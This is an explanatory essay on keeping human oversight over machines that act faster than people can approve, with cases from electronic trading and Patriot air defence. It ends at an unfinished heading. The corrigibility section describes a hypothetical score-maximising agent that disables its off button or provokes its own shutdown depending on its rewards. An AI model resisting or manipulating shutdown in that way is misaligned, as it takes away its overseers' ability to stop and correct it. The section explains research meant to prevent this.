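# Human oversight at machine speed: trading, air defence, cyber defence and the lessons for AI

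## Reaction time and the human role

Human oversight of a machine means that a person can direct, check or stop what it does. The most familiar form is approval, in which a person accepts or rejects the machine's proposed action before it happens. Some machines now act too fast or too often for that. Trading programs buy and sell shares in a tiny fraction of a second. An air defence battery may have only seconds to shoot at an incoming missile. Intruders in a computer network can reach the next machine while security staff are still reading the first alert. The equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, cuts off a faulty power line or brakes a train has to work whether or not anyone is watching.

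People in these fields have mostly stopped approving each action and now keep control in other ways, such as writing rules beforehand or being able to undo actions later. AI agents now raise the same problem in a more general form. These programs use AI models to carry out tasks such as writing and running code, whereas earlier chatbots only answered questions.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's role come from control engineering, where a "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds these terms in a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Writers later added a middle position, "on the loop".

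A person is in the loop when the machine acts only after that person approves. A banking app that holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm" works this way. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene, like a driver using adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates to keep its distance from the car ahead. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time, as with a car's airbag.

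*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, has definitions of human control that are among the clearest. With in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most decisions. With on-the-loop control, also called supervisory control, the system runs everything automatically while an operator sets goals, monitors, and steps in when necessary. With autonomy, the system has full control and people can neither guide it nor intervene. Hawley treats these as regions on a continuum. A ten-level scale from 1978, reproduced by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, divides the continuum more finely.

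Official definitions can differ from Hawley's, as he notes. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), puts a human "in the loop" whenever a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. That includes "fire and forget" missiles, although the missile may finish the attack by itself after launch. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) is stricter and classes a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three law professors whom DiNapoli quotes, count anyone who takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm as "in the loop", so their term also covers "on the loop". Usage in AI research is closer to Hawley's. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a human on the loop is a supervisor who intervenes only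 when necessary.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop describing people as "in the loop" or "on the loop". He points out that which term applies depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, since she steers and switches the system on and off, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. He also objects that the terms set no standard for what the person contributes, so an operator who isn't paying attention still counts as present.

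Both objections are much weaker if one applies the terms to one kind of action at a time and asks whether a person could change the outcome. The driver is in the loop for choosing the cruising speed and on the loop for braking. A supervisor who has no time to act is out of the loop, even if the manual lists the role as supervisory.

### When the person is too slow

Whether a person can change the outcome depends on two quantities. Time to harm is the time between the first detectable sign of an error and serious damage. Response time is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. A person can prevent the damage only if

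response time < time to harm.

In most cases that matter, reflexes account for little of the response time. A driver can reach the brake in about a second, but an officer deciding whether a blip on a radar screen is an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft may need to ask somebody. Operators of Patriot, a US air defence missile system, have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues judge this too short to sort out false targets or identify friendly aircraft. Even minutes can be too short. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 while its staff looked for the fault.

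Engineers in refineries and chemical plants have turned the comparison into a design rule. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, asks for alarm settings that leave operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. (The industry's own phrase can mislead a newcomer. In EEMUA's *Operator Response Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, the term means the time available between the alarm and the moment when someone must act. It does not mean the time a person needs.)

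A designer can therefore give operators more time by setting the alarm to go off earlier, though this also produces more false alarms. The available time is counted from the first detectable sign of a problem, but operators can use it only if someone sees that sign. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the control room had no indication of it, so the operators lost time without knowing it.

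The other approach is to help the person decide faster, using software that can gather the evidence, rank it and suggest what to do. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, argues that this has a limit. AI tools may cut the time spent observing and interpreting almost to zero, but the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a human has to decide.

### When there is too much to review

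A person can be the bottleneck even when nothing is urgent. Suppose a company's AI agents make 200 changes to customer records an hour, and the company wants a person to check each one, which takes two minutes. The review load, which is the number of decisions that need review multiplied by the time each review takes, is 200 × 2 = 400 minutes of work every hour. One reviewer can do at most 60 minutes of work an hour, so the company needs 400 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.7, or about seven, reviewers at a time, working without breaks. Round-the-clock cover in eight-hour shifts requires 21.

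If the company hires six reviewers, 20 actions, or 40 minutes of work, are left over each hour. After eight hours, 160 actions are waiting, and the six reviewers need about 53 minutes to clear them. A change that could safely wait ten minutes may not be able to wait an hour, so having too few reviewers can make responses too slow. A single reviewer could either check 30 of the 200 actions properly each hour and let the rest through, or spend 18 seconds on each.

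IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes an "alarm flood" as alarms arriving faster than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two control-room operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That is 25 a minute, or 25 times the rate in IChemE's example. Most of the plant's 2,040 alarms appeared as "high" priority, though many only gave information, and the operators missed the ones that could have prevented the explosion. The official investigation recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor and ensuring that a plant's ultimate safety does not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

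Even people who only supervise seem to have a limit to how much they can handle. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once, with no manual steering. The operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both slow and fast tempos. Studies of air traffic control found that performance declined at a similar point, beyond 16 aircraft. Cummings and colleagues call these results narrow, and there is no reason to expect the same number for AI agents, whose actions can take far longer to understand than the course of a missile.

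Overloaded reviewers tend to approve faster rather than visibly stop reviewing, until they are barely checking. The Cipher Brief piece calls this the worst of both options, since the review still takes time but no longer catches much. One of its examples shows that having enough reviewers doesn't help if they lack the skill to judge the work. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had engineers in China maintain US government cloud systems and paid less technically skilled "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the changes for them. The escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

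### Rivals, attackers and physics

The machines in these fields are fast for different reasons, and the reason matters to anyone who wants to slow them down. In trading, the pressure comes from rivals, because if two firms spot the same mispriced share, the quicker one gets it. In air defence and cyber defence, it comes from attackers, who choose when to strike and how much warning they give. In reactors, power grids and railways, it comes from physical processes that no agreement can slow, such as the damage a short circuit does to equipment.

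Rivals and attackers speed up in response to faster defences, whereas a reactor does not heat up faster because its operators have installed a quicker shutdown system. Each side therefore has to keep getting faster, and a margin that was comfortable one year can be gone the next. The Cipher Brief piece cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. The figure depends on how hard people look for attacks, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact dates. Generals make the same argument about missiles and aircraft. DiNapoli quotes Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North American airspace, telling senators in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans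 on the loop, so as to decide "at the speed of relevance".

Rivals, unlike attackers, can all be made to follow the same rule. When an exchange halts trading, it halts every firm, so none loses ground to the others by stopping. No authority can halt an incoming missile or a foreign intelligence service in this way, so a defender who adds a review step slows only itself.

### Where control can go instead

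When nobody can approve each action, human control can sit in five other places.

| Control | What people do | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | Watch, and stop an action that the machine will otherwise carry out | A response time shorter than the time to harm |
| Pre-set limit | Fix a bound in advance, which the machine enforces without asking again | Foreseeing what could go wrong, and measuring it |
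| Pause | Halt activity for a while, or write the rule that halts it, and use the time to think | A wait that does little harm |
| Cancellation afterwards | Review what happened and undo it | Actions that someone can reverse |
| Automatic shutdown | Choose in advance the danger signs at which the machine stops | A safe state |

A safe state is a condition that people can put a system into at any moment and in which it does little or no further harm. A train stopped at a signal is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot reach one quickly.

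Approval and veto are easy to confuse because the same person may sit at the same screen, but they differ in what happens when that person does nothing. A machine that needs approval, which Cummings and colleagues call management by consent, does not act, while one subject only to a veto, or management by exception, goes ahead. Slowness or inattention therefore makes the machine less likely to act under approval and more likely to act under a veto.

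The other four controls depend much less on fast human reactions. With limits and automatic shutdown, people decide in advance, when they have time to think but less information. For example, the US weapons directive requires designers to test that an autonomous weapon finishes its attack within the period and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or requests further input from the operator. Cancellation lets people decide afterwards, when they have better information but some of the damage may be permanent. A pause gives them time to decide while events are still under way.

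A kill switch, a control that stops a system's activity at once, can fall into more than one category in the table. One operated by a person is limited by that person's response time, while one triggered by software is a form of automatic shutdown.

### Correctable AI

All five controls rely on the machine not resisting them. A reactor does not try to keep its control rods out, and a trading program does not try to hide orders from a clerk who wants to cancel them. Some AI researchers doubt that we can assume the same of very capable AI.

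A correctable AI system lets its operators stop, change or overrule it and does not resist. Researchers call this property corrigibility, a word suggested in 2014 by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, had been discussing the idea and announced it as a new problem area that October in *New paper* (2014). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets at least four requirements. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

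AI systems in 2015 were easy to correct, as Soares and colleagues wrote, because their makers could stop them and change them. A corrigible system would also have no incentive to resist, even if it could. A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose that an agent, built to maximise a score, expects 10 points if it carries on with its task, and that there is an even chance that someone will press its off button. If shutting down on command is worth 2 points, leaving the button alone yields 6 on average (half of 10 plus half of 2). Disabling the button, with a penalty of 1 point, yields 9, so the agent disables it. If the designers raise the reward for shutting down to 14, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. If the penalty is 1 point for either preventing or causing a press, the agent gains nothing from doing so at any shutdown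 reward from 8 to 12. That range narrows as the penalty shrinks, and with no penalty only a reward of exactly 10 leaves the agent with nothing to gain.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this and regard such balancing as a partial answer. *Human Control* (2023), a later review of definitions and algorithms, lists several other attempts, but none meets all of the review's criteria. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a more recent machine-learning paper, gives a recipe meant to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without loss of performance. Making sure a trained system ends up with the goal its makers wrote down is a separate problem.

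Even if an AI system were perfectly willing to be overseen, people could review only so many of its actions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls corrigibility straightforwardly desirable for now but warns that it may come to conflict with letting agents work by themselves, because an agent that keeps its user informed and in control may have to check in more often than the user wants. An agent that took 200 actions an hour and asked about each one would be correctable but nearly useless.

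People have decades of experience with machines whose actions nobody could supervise one at a time, in trading, air defence, cyber defence and the automatic shutdown of reactors, grids and trains. The question is which controls kept working, under what conditions, and whether those conditions hold for general-purpose AI agents that people want to be able to correct and stop.

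## The speed race in electronic trading

A stock exchange lists the standing offers to buy and sell each share in a limit order book. Anyone who wants to trade at once has to accept one of those offers. The spread is the gap between the lowest price at which someone will sell and the highest price at which someone will buy, and a wide spread makes trading expensive. If two people offer the same price, the exchange fills the earlier offer first. That rule goes back to the days of human traders, who could only be early by a second or so, and it still applies when a computer is early by a few millionths of a second.

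### From the trading floor to microseconds

In the 1990s people still handled most trades. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares might hire a floor broker on the New York Stock Exchange, who stood at the IBM post and bought a little at a time through the day to avoid driving up the price. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how programs took over this work once it became cheaper to copy the broker in software. By their account, algorithms' share of US trading volume rose from almost nothing to about a third in roughly ten years.

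In early 2001 the average large stock on the New York exchange generated about 35 electronic messages a minute (orders, cancellations and trade reports), or one every 1.7 seconds. By the end of 2005 it generated about 250, or one every quarter of a second. At that rate, checking each message for ten seconds would have required 42 people for a single stock. Many of the messages never led to a trade. A Nasdaq executive said in 2007 that customers used to send one order for each trade but now sent 50, because their programs cancelled so many orders.

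The race then moved to speeds no person can perceive. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) write that firms commonly measured their speed in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) a decade earlier, but now used microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths). On the London Stock Exchange in 2015, the fastest firms reacted to an update from the exchange in about 29 microseconds. A trader who takes one second to approve an order takes about 34,000 times as long.

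A firm that kept a person in the loop for each order would have lost almost every race for an obvious bargain. It would also have been the last to withdraw its own standing offers when news arrived, which would have made them bargains for other firms. So people moved out of the loop for individual trades and into other work, such as writing and testing the strategies, setting their limits and watching the results.

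### Why every firm pays for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why the race continues even when every firm is fast. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index jumps in Chicago. Funds that track the same index are now worth more too, but the offers to sell them are "stale", meaning they still stand at the old price. Every fast firm sees the public price jump at about the same moment. The firms that posted the stale offers try to cancel them, while the others try to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. The exchange's computer processes messages one at a time, so one firm comes first even if all are equally fast.

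A market maker is a firm that makes its living by posting offers for others to accept. When one of its offers becomes outdated, it tries to cancel the offer before a rival can snipe it by accepting the old price. If N firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, the market maker loses this race with probability (N − 1)/N, or nine times out of ten with ten firms, as Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) explain in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*.

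In an example with two firms, A offers to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01, and then public news lifts their value to $100.05. If B's order arrives before A's cancellation, B gains 4 cents a share, or $40, and A loses $40. If the cancellation arrives first, neither gains or loses. Each outcome is equally likely, so on average B gains $20 and A loses $20. A could have been the sniper instead, and gained $20 on average. A will therefore post offers only if the spread it earns from ordinary customers covers both the $20 it loses and the $20 it gives up by not sniping. So customers pay $40 for each such jump, and each firm earns $20 on average in either role.

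Suppose there are 250,000 jumps like this a year across all the shares the two firms trade. The prize is then $10 million a year, or $5 million for each firm. Now somebody offers a faster connection to the exchange for $3 million a year.

| Yearly profit, in millions | B does not buy | B buys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A does not buy | A $5, B $5 | A $0, B $7 |
| A buys | A $7, B $0 | A $2, B $2 |

If only A buys the connection, it wins every race and keeps the whole prize, less the $3 million. If both buy it, they are equally fast again and each has spent $3 million. Whatever B does, A does better by buying (it makes $7 million instead of $5 million if B doesn't buy, and $2 million instead of nothing if B does), and B is in the same position. So both buy, though each would be $3 million better off if neither did. Customers pay $10 million in every case. When a still faster connection comes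 on sale, the firms face the same choice again.

If a firm added a human check while its rival stayed fast, it would be in the same position as the firm that didn't buy the connection, and its earnings from the race would fall from $2 million to nothing. It could still trade for reasons that don't depend on speed, as pension funds do.

### Counting the races in London

For years nobody could say how much this mattered, because ordinary market data record successful orders but not the failed attempts of traders who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues could study both because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest UK companies. The data covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and contained some 2.2 billion messages.

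The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the first. For each company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, they found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average and most commonly by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of random delays inside the exchange's computers.

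Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them. Snipers won about 90% of races, and market makers cancelled their stale offers in time in only about 10%. Much of the sniping was by the six fastest firms, taking offers that slower firms had posted. This differs a little from the two-firm example, where both firms are fast, but Aquilina and colleagues show that it also fits the model.

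The average race was worth about £2. Averaged over all trading outside races, the cost came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or about £53 on an order of £1 million. The average spread that traders actually paid was just over 3 basis points, so the researchers estimate that eliminating such races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

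The global figure is the least certain, because it rests on nine weeks of data from one exchange, and alternative definitions of a race put it between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. Budish also helped devise the theory that he and his colleagues were testing. The London count is harder to dispute, because the records include the failed messages. A cost of half a basis point is negligible for a household but adds up for a large fund that trades constantly, and Aquilina and colleagues do not claim that small savers should worry.

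### The case for fast trading

Defenders of automated trading reply, with good evidence, that it made markets cheaper to use. Until early 2003 the New York exchange's specialists, who each oversaw trading in particular stocks, published the best available prices by hand. The exchange then began to publish a new price automatically whenever the order book changed, which gave algorithms much quicker feedback. It introduced the change at different times for different stocks, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare stocks that had the new system with those that did not yet have it.

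Spreads on large stocks narrowed. Market makers also lost less to better-informed or faster traders, presumably because their own programs could update stale offers quickly. The researchers found no significant effect for smaller stocks, though their test was weaker there. They were surprised to find that the firms supplying the offers kept part of the gain, perhaps because few good algorithms were competing yet.

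These results are consistent with the London ones because the New York study compares algorithms with the people they replaced, whereas the London study compares a market full of racing algorithms with one in which they have no reason to race. Aquilina and colleagues agree that automation has made trading cheaper overall, but note that most of the savings seem to date from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. The later gains in speed, from milliseconds to microseconds, have brought much less benefit. Hendershott and colleagues had themselves warned that both sides of the market might spend money on better algorithms in an unproductive arms race.

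### Speed bumps

If every firm loses by slowing down alone, the exchange can slow all of them instead. IEX, an American trading venue that became a full exchange in 2016, delays messages by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of optical fibre.

The delay helps because IEX does not apply it to its own price updates. Customers can place orders whose price follows the wider market, and IEX updates those prices without waiting, so the stale price is gone by the time a sniper's message comes out of the coil. Delaying every message equally would not change who wins. In the example, A's cancellation and B's order would both arrive 350 microseconds later, in the same sequence as before.

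Other proposals would delay only the orders that accept a standing offer and let cancellations through at once, so that A would nearly always cancel in time. Critics object that this makes offers less dependable, because a firm can withdraw one just as a customer tries to accept it. Cboe, an American exchange company, proposed such a delay for its EDGA exchange in 2019, and the US securities regulator rejected it in 2020. Aquilina and colleagues also list speed-bump proposals by the Chicago Stock Exchange in 2016 and by ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. They see no broad consensus among regulators about what to do.

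### Batch auctions and Taiwan

Budish and colleagues propose a more thorough change, an exchange that collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at once at a single price. Suppose the $3 million connection gives A a lead of 10 microseconds. In a continuous market, A wins every race with that lead. In an auction every tenth of a second (100,000 microseconds), the lead matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before the cut-off, about once in 10,000 times. It would then be worth about $1,000 a year, and neither firm would pay $3 million for it. Snipers in the same batch must also compete on price, since being first no longer counts.

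Taiwan had run a slower version of this for years. Between 2010 and 2014, the Taiwan Stock Exchange cut the interval between its auctions in four steps from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that this improved the market's overall quality. On 23 March 2020, after the pandemic sell-off had wiped $340 billion off the market in two weeks, the exchange replaced these auctions with continuous trading. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that it had been the only major market to run such auctions throughout the trading day, and that the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give traders more information before they placed orders.

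To separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic, Indriawan and colleagues matched each of the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with a similar Korean one and compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020. Market makers' estimated losses from price moves just after a trade, the cost that sniping creates, rose by 36.4%. The spread that traders paid rose by only 5.1%, because the part that covers market makers' other costs and profits shrank by 10.9%. Trading volume also rose. The spread rose mainly in heavily traded stocks. In the rest, the larger losses were offset by the fall in the other part of the spread. Prices reflected new information better on some measures and worse on others.

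Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about costs. Using Hong Kong as the comparison, the firm, a market maker whose business is continuous trading, found lower spreads and more stable prices after the switch. The Korean comparison deserves more weight, since Indriawan and colleagues matched the stocks one by one and got similar results whether or not they included the worst months of the pandemic. Both studies found that volume rose.

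The evidence from Taiwan does not show whether auctions every tenth of a second would work, since even its shortest interval, five seconds, was 50 times longer. Cutting the interval from 25 seconds to 5 improved the market, but replacing the auctions with continuous trading seems to have made the busiest stocks more expensive to trade. Both could be true if the best interval is short but not zero. These slowdowns remove the reward for being microseconds faster, but they do not bring back human approval, because even five seconds would give a trader little time to approve anything, except perhaps in a single stock.

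### Why exchanges don't slow down

In the 2010 Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, calculated in 2019 that holding batch auctions a minute apart would make price crashes significantly less severe. He observed that batch auctions had not caught on despite their advantages, and called for carefully designed market experiments to find out why.

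One likely reason is that an exchange that ended the race would give up income. Indriawan and colleagues point out that exchanges earn more when volume is higher, and that races generate volume. Budish gives a different account of where that income comes from. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk he gave, exchanges make their money by selling data and speed, not from trading fees.

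The auctions that do exist mostly run beside continuous trading, so firms that want to race can still do so there. Cboe won approval in March 2021 to hold auctions on BYX, one of its smaller American exchanges, but planned to keep the continuous order book open as well. In London, Turquoise, a trading platform of the London Stock Exchange, ran auctions at random times within one of its order books. According to Markets Media, a trade publication, this made the book harder for aggressive traders to target.

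A venue can therefore slow everyone who trades there, which a single firm cannot do, but it cannot slow trades elsewhere. When Aquilina and colleagues wrote, American shares traded on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so an exchange that slowed everyone risked losing business to one that didn't. Taiwan's exchange had little such competition, which may be part of why it could run auctions for so long. In a market split among many venues, the venues face much the same choice as the two firms in the example, and the rule has to come from somebody with authority over all of them. Calls to slow AI development run into the same difficulty.

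## Air and missile defence

Air defence crews cannot slow incoming missiles the way an exchange can slow trading, so for the fastest targets they no longer approve each shot and instead rely on a veto. The system fires unless the operator objects in time, even if the operator has misread the screen or is still working out what it shows.

The fullest record of a human veto in combat comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, mostly because its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Army then asked Hawley and his colleagues at its research laboratory how this had happened.

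### Patriot's two modes

The rule for anti-aircraft gunners was to shoot at whatever threatened them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, describe how missiles changed this from the mid-1950s. A missile cost too much to fire in volleys, so somebody had to decide which unit would fire one, or at most two, at each approaching bomber. At first, computers only relayed messages. Later, a system called Missile Minder recommended which unit should take which target. Patriot, which entered service in January 1984, put this kind of logic into the weapon itself.

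A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a control van, where operators see aircraft and missiles as icons on a screen. The radar detects an object, and the computer works out its height, speed and path and classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The operators combine this with information from outside the system to judge whether the object is hostile and whether the rules allow them to shoot. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight, but has very little time to do so. The two modes are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce.

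The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and semi-automatic mode was good enough for that. A jet flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, while a short-range ballistic missile coming down at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres. Hawley writes that engaging such a missile is too complex, and leaves too little time, for people to take part directly. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot at ballistic missiles. Crews first used it in the 1991 Gulf War, when they switched to automatic mode to engage the crude Iraqi missiles known as Scuds.

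### Logic from a nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that his colleagues had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, the first American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to engage, its computer mostly ran the battle by itself. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system that had to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, because few other objects fly there and a mistaken launch matters little next to a nuclear explosion.

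Patriot covers the lower sky, where there are many friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar signals. Suppose, in a hypothetical war, that friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights within Patriot's view and the computer mistakes one in 10,000 for a missile, or two in total. If the enemy fires 900 missiles and Patriot engages them all along with the two aircraft, two of its 902 engagements, or 0.2%, are against friends. If the enemy fires only nine, two of 11 are, or 18%. An operator who trusts the computer will be wrong in a much larger share of engagements when the enemy fires few missiles, even though the computer is equally accurate in both cases.

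Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s, when some in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to operate the system. The studies suggested that the mode's rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence how the computer chose targets. When Patriot entered service, the Army directed crews not to use automatic mode. It stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

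The Gulf War made the Army more confident in Patriot, but that confidence rested on a success rate that was probably far too high. President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Crews also reported near misses with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. By Hawley's account, the Army nevertheless came home very pleased with itself, cut the training and experience of its crews, and went on using automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper that applied research on people and automation to air defence and argued for caution, but it had no effect.

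### The Tornado and the F-18

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The operators took this to mean that their battery was about to be hit, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Hawley does not state which operating mode the battery was in.

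Commanders now wanted a further check before Patriot fired again, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't launch anything until somebody returned a launcher to ready, so in effect firing once more required a person's approval instead of going ahead unless someone vetoed it.

In early April, a Patriot battalion's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The battalion's tactical director, who oversaw its batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready would fire at once. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

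A Patriot crew fired two PAC-3 interceptors at what the system presented as a ballistic missile. The PAC-3, the newer Patriot interceptor, uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by direct impact. There was no missile, and the interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Hawley believes the launch crew never knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

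The standby arrangement had a flaw unrelated to reaction time. The same action prepared the weapon and fired it, so nobody could do one without the other. When a person in the loop decided to prepare the weapon and acted on that decision, the system fired it.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight Iraqi missiles shot down and possibly a ninth. Eleven engagements were enough to show that the problem was serious, but they are too few to estimate how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war, especially as the rate depends on how many real missiles there are to shoot at.

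Army investigators recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias. He traces the shootdowns mainly to earlier decisions. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but the developers assumed that operators would compensate and never tested whether they could. Information about the errors did not reach the training courses. Army culture encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. A specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

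Some of the causes lay outside the control van. The United States had deployed 40 Patriot batteries and its allies another 22. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT and a longstanding critic of Patriot, suspects that radar signals from neighbouring batteries created false targets. The Defense Science Board found that the coded signals friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had worked very poorly. Batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft and could have told them to hold fire. Even with a full minute to decide, a crew would have had little information beyond the computer's own classification.

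### When Patriot lost its authority to fire

Army Patriot units operate under Air Force control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required them to get specific authorisation for every shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get an answer, so Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, and he thinks it was luck that no more ballistic missiles came. A similar restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

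The rule replaced the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft with the risk of letting a missile through. Suppose that a missile heading for a base would kill 20 people, that a friendly aircraft carries two, and that interceptors always hit. If nobody has time to check, and the chance that the target is a missile is p, holding fire loses 20p lives on average and firing loses 2(1 − p). Firing is the better choice if p is greater than 2/22, or about 9%. In 2003, nine of the 11 targets (82%) were missiles. So on these numbers firing was the better choice even with Patriot's poor record, and the Air Force's rule would have led to more deaths if Iraq had kept launching.

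The calculation overstates Patriot's benefit, because some interceptors miss and many missiles land where they harm nobody. It also treats the two errors as fixed, although better identification could reduce one without increasing the other. But it shows why a rule that seems cautious may not be, since holding fire is also dangerous when a battery is under attack.

The Army later found a better way to restore operator approval, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). A feature called Weapon Safe makes Patriot wait until an operator explicitly consents to engaging a particular target. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but avoids the risk that they could fire when made ready again. The Army also changed the chain of command to give more oversight of each shot, and trained crews to question the computer's classification.

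These repairs have had mixed results. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software with a larger command post meant to give the crew a fuller picture. Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", and he blames much of this on training that completed its scheduled events without making the crews competent. In 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

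Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. He accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that approves every shot, and that trusting the system too little can also cause disaster. Weapon Safe suits a war like that of 2003, with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. In a heavy missile attack, a crew might have to turn Weapon Safe off. The important human decision may therefore be the choice of mode, which commanders have more time to make than a decision about a single shot.

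### The Vincennes

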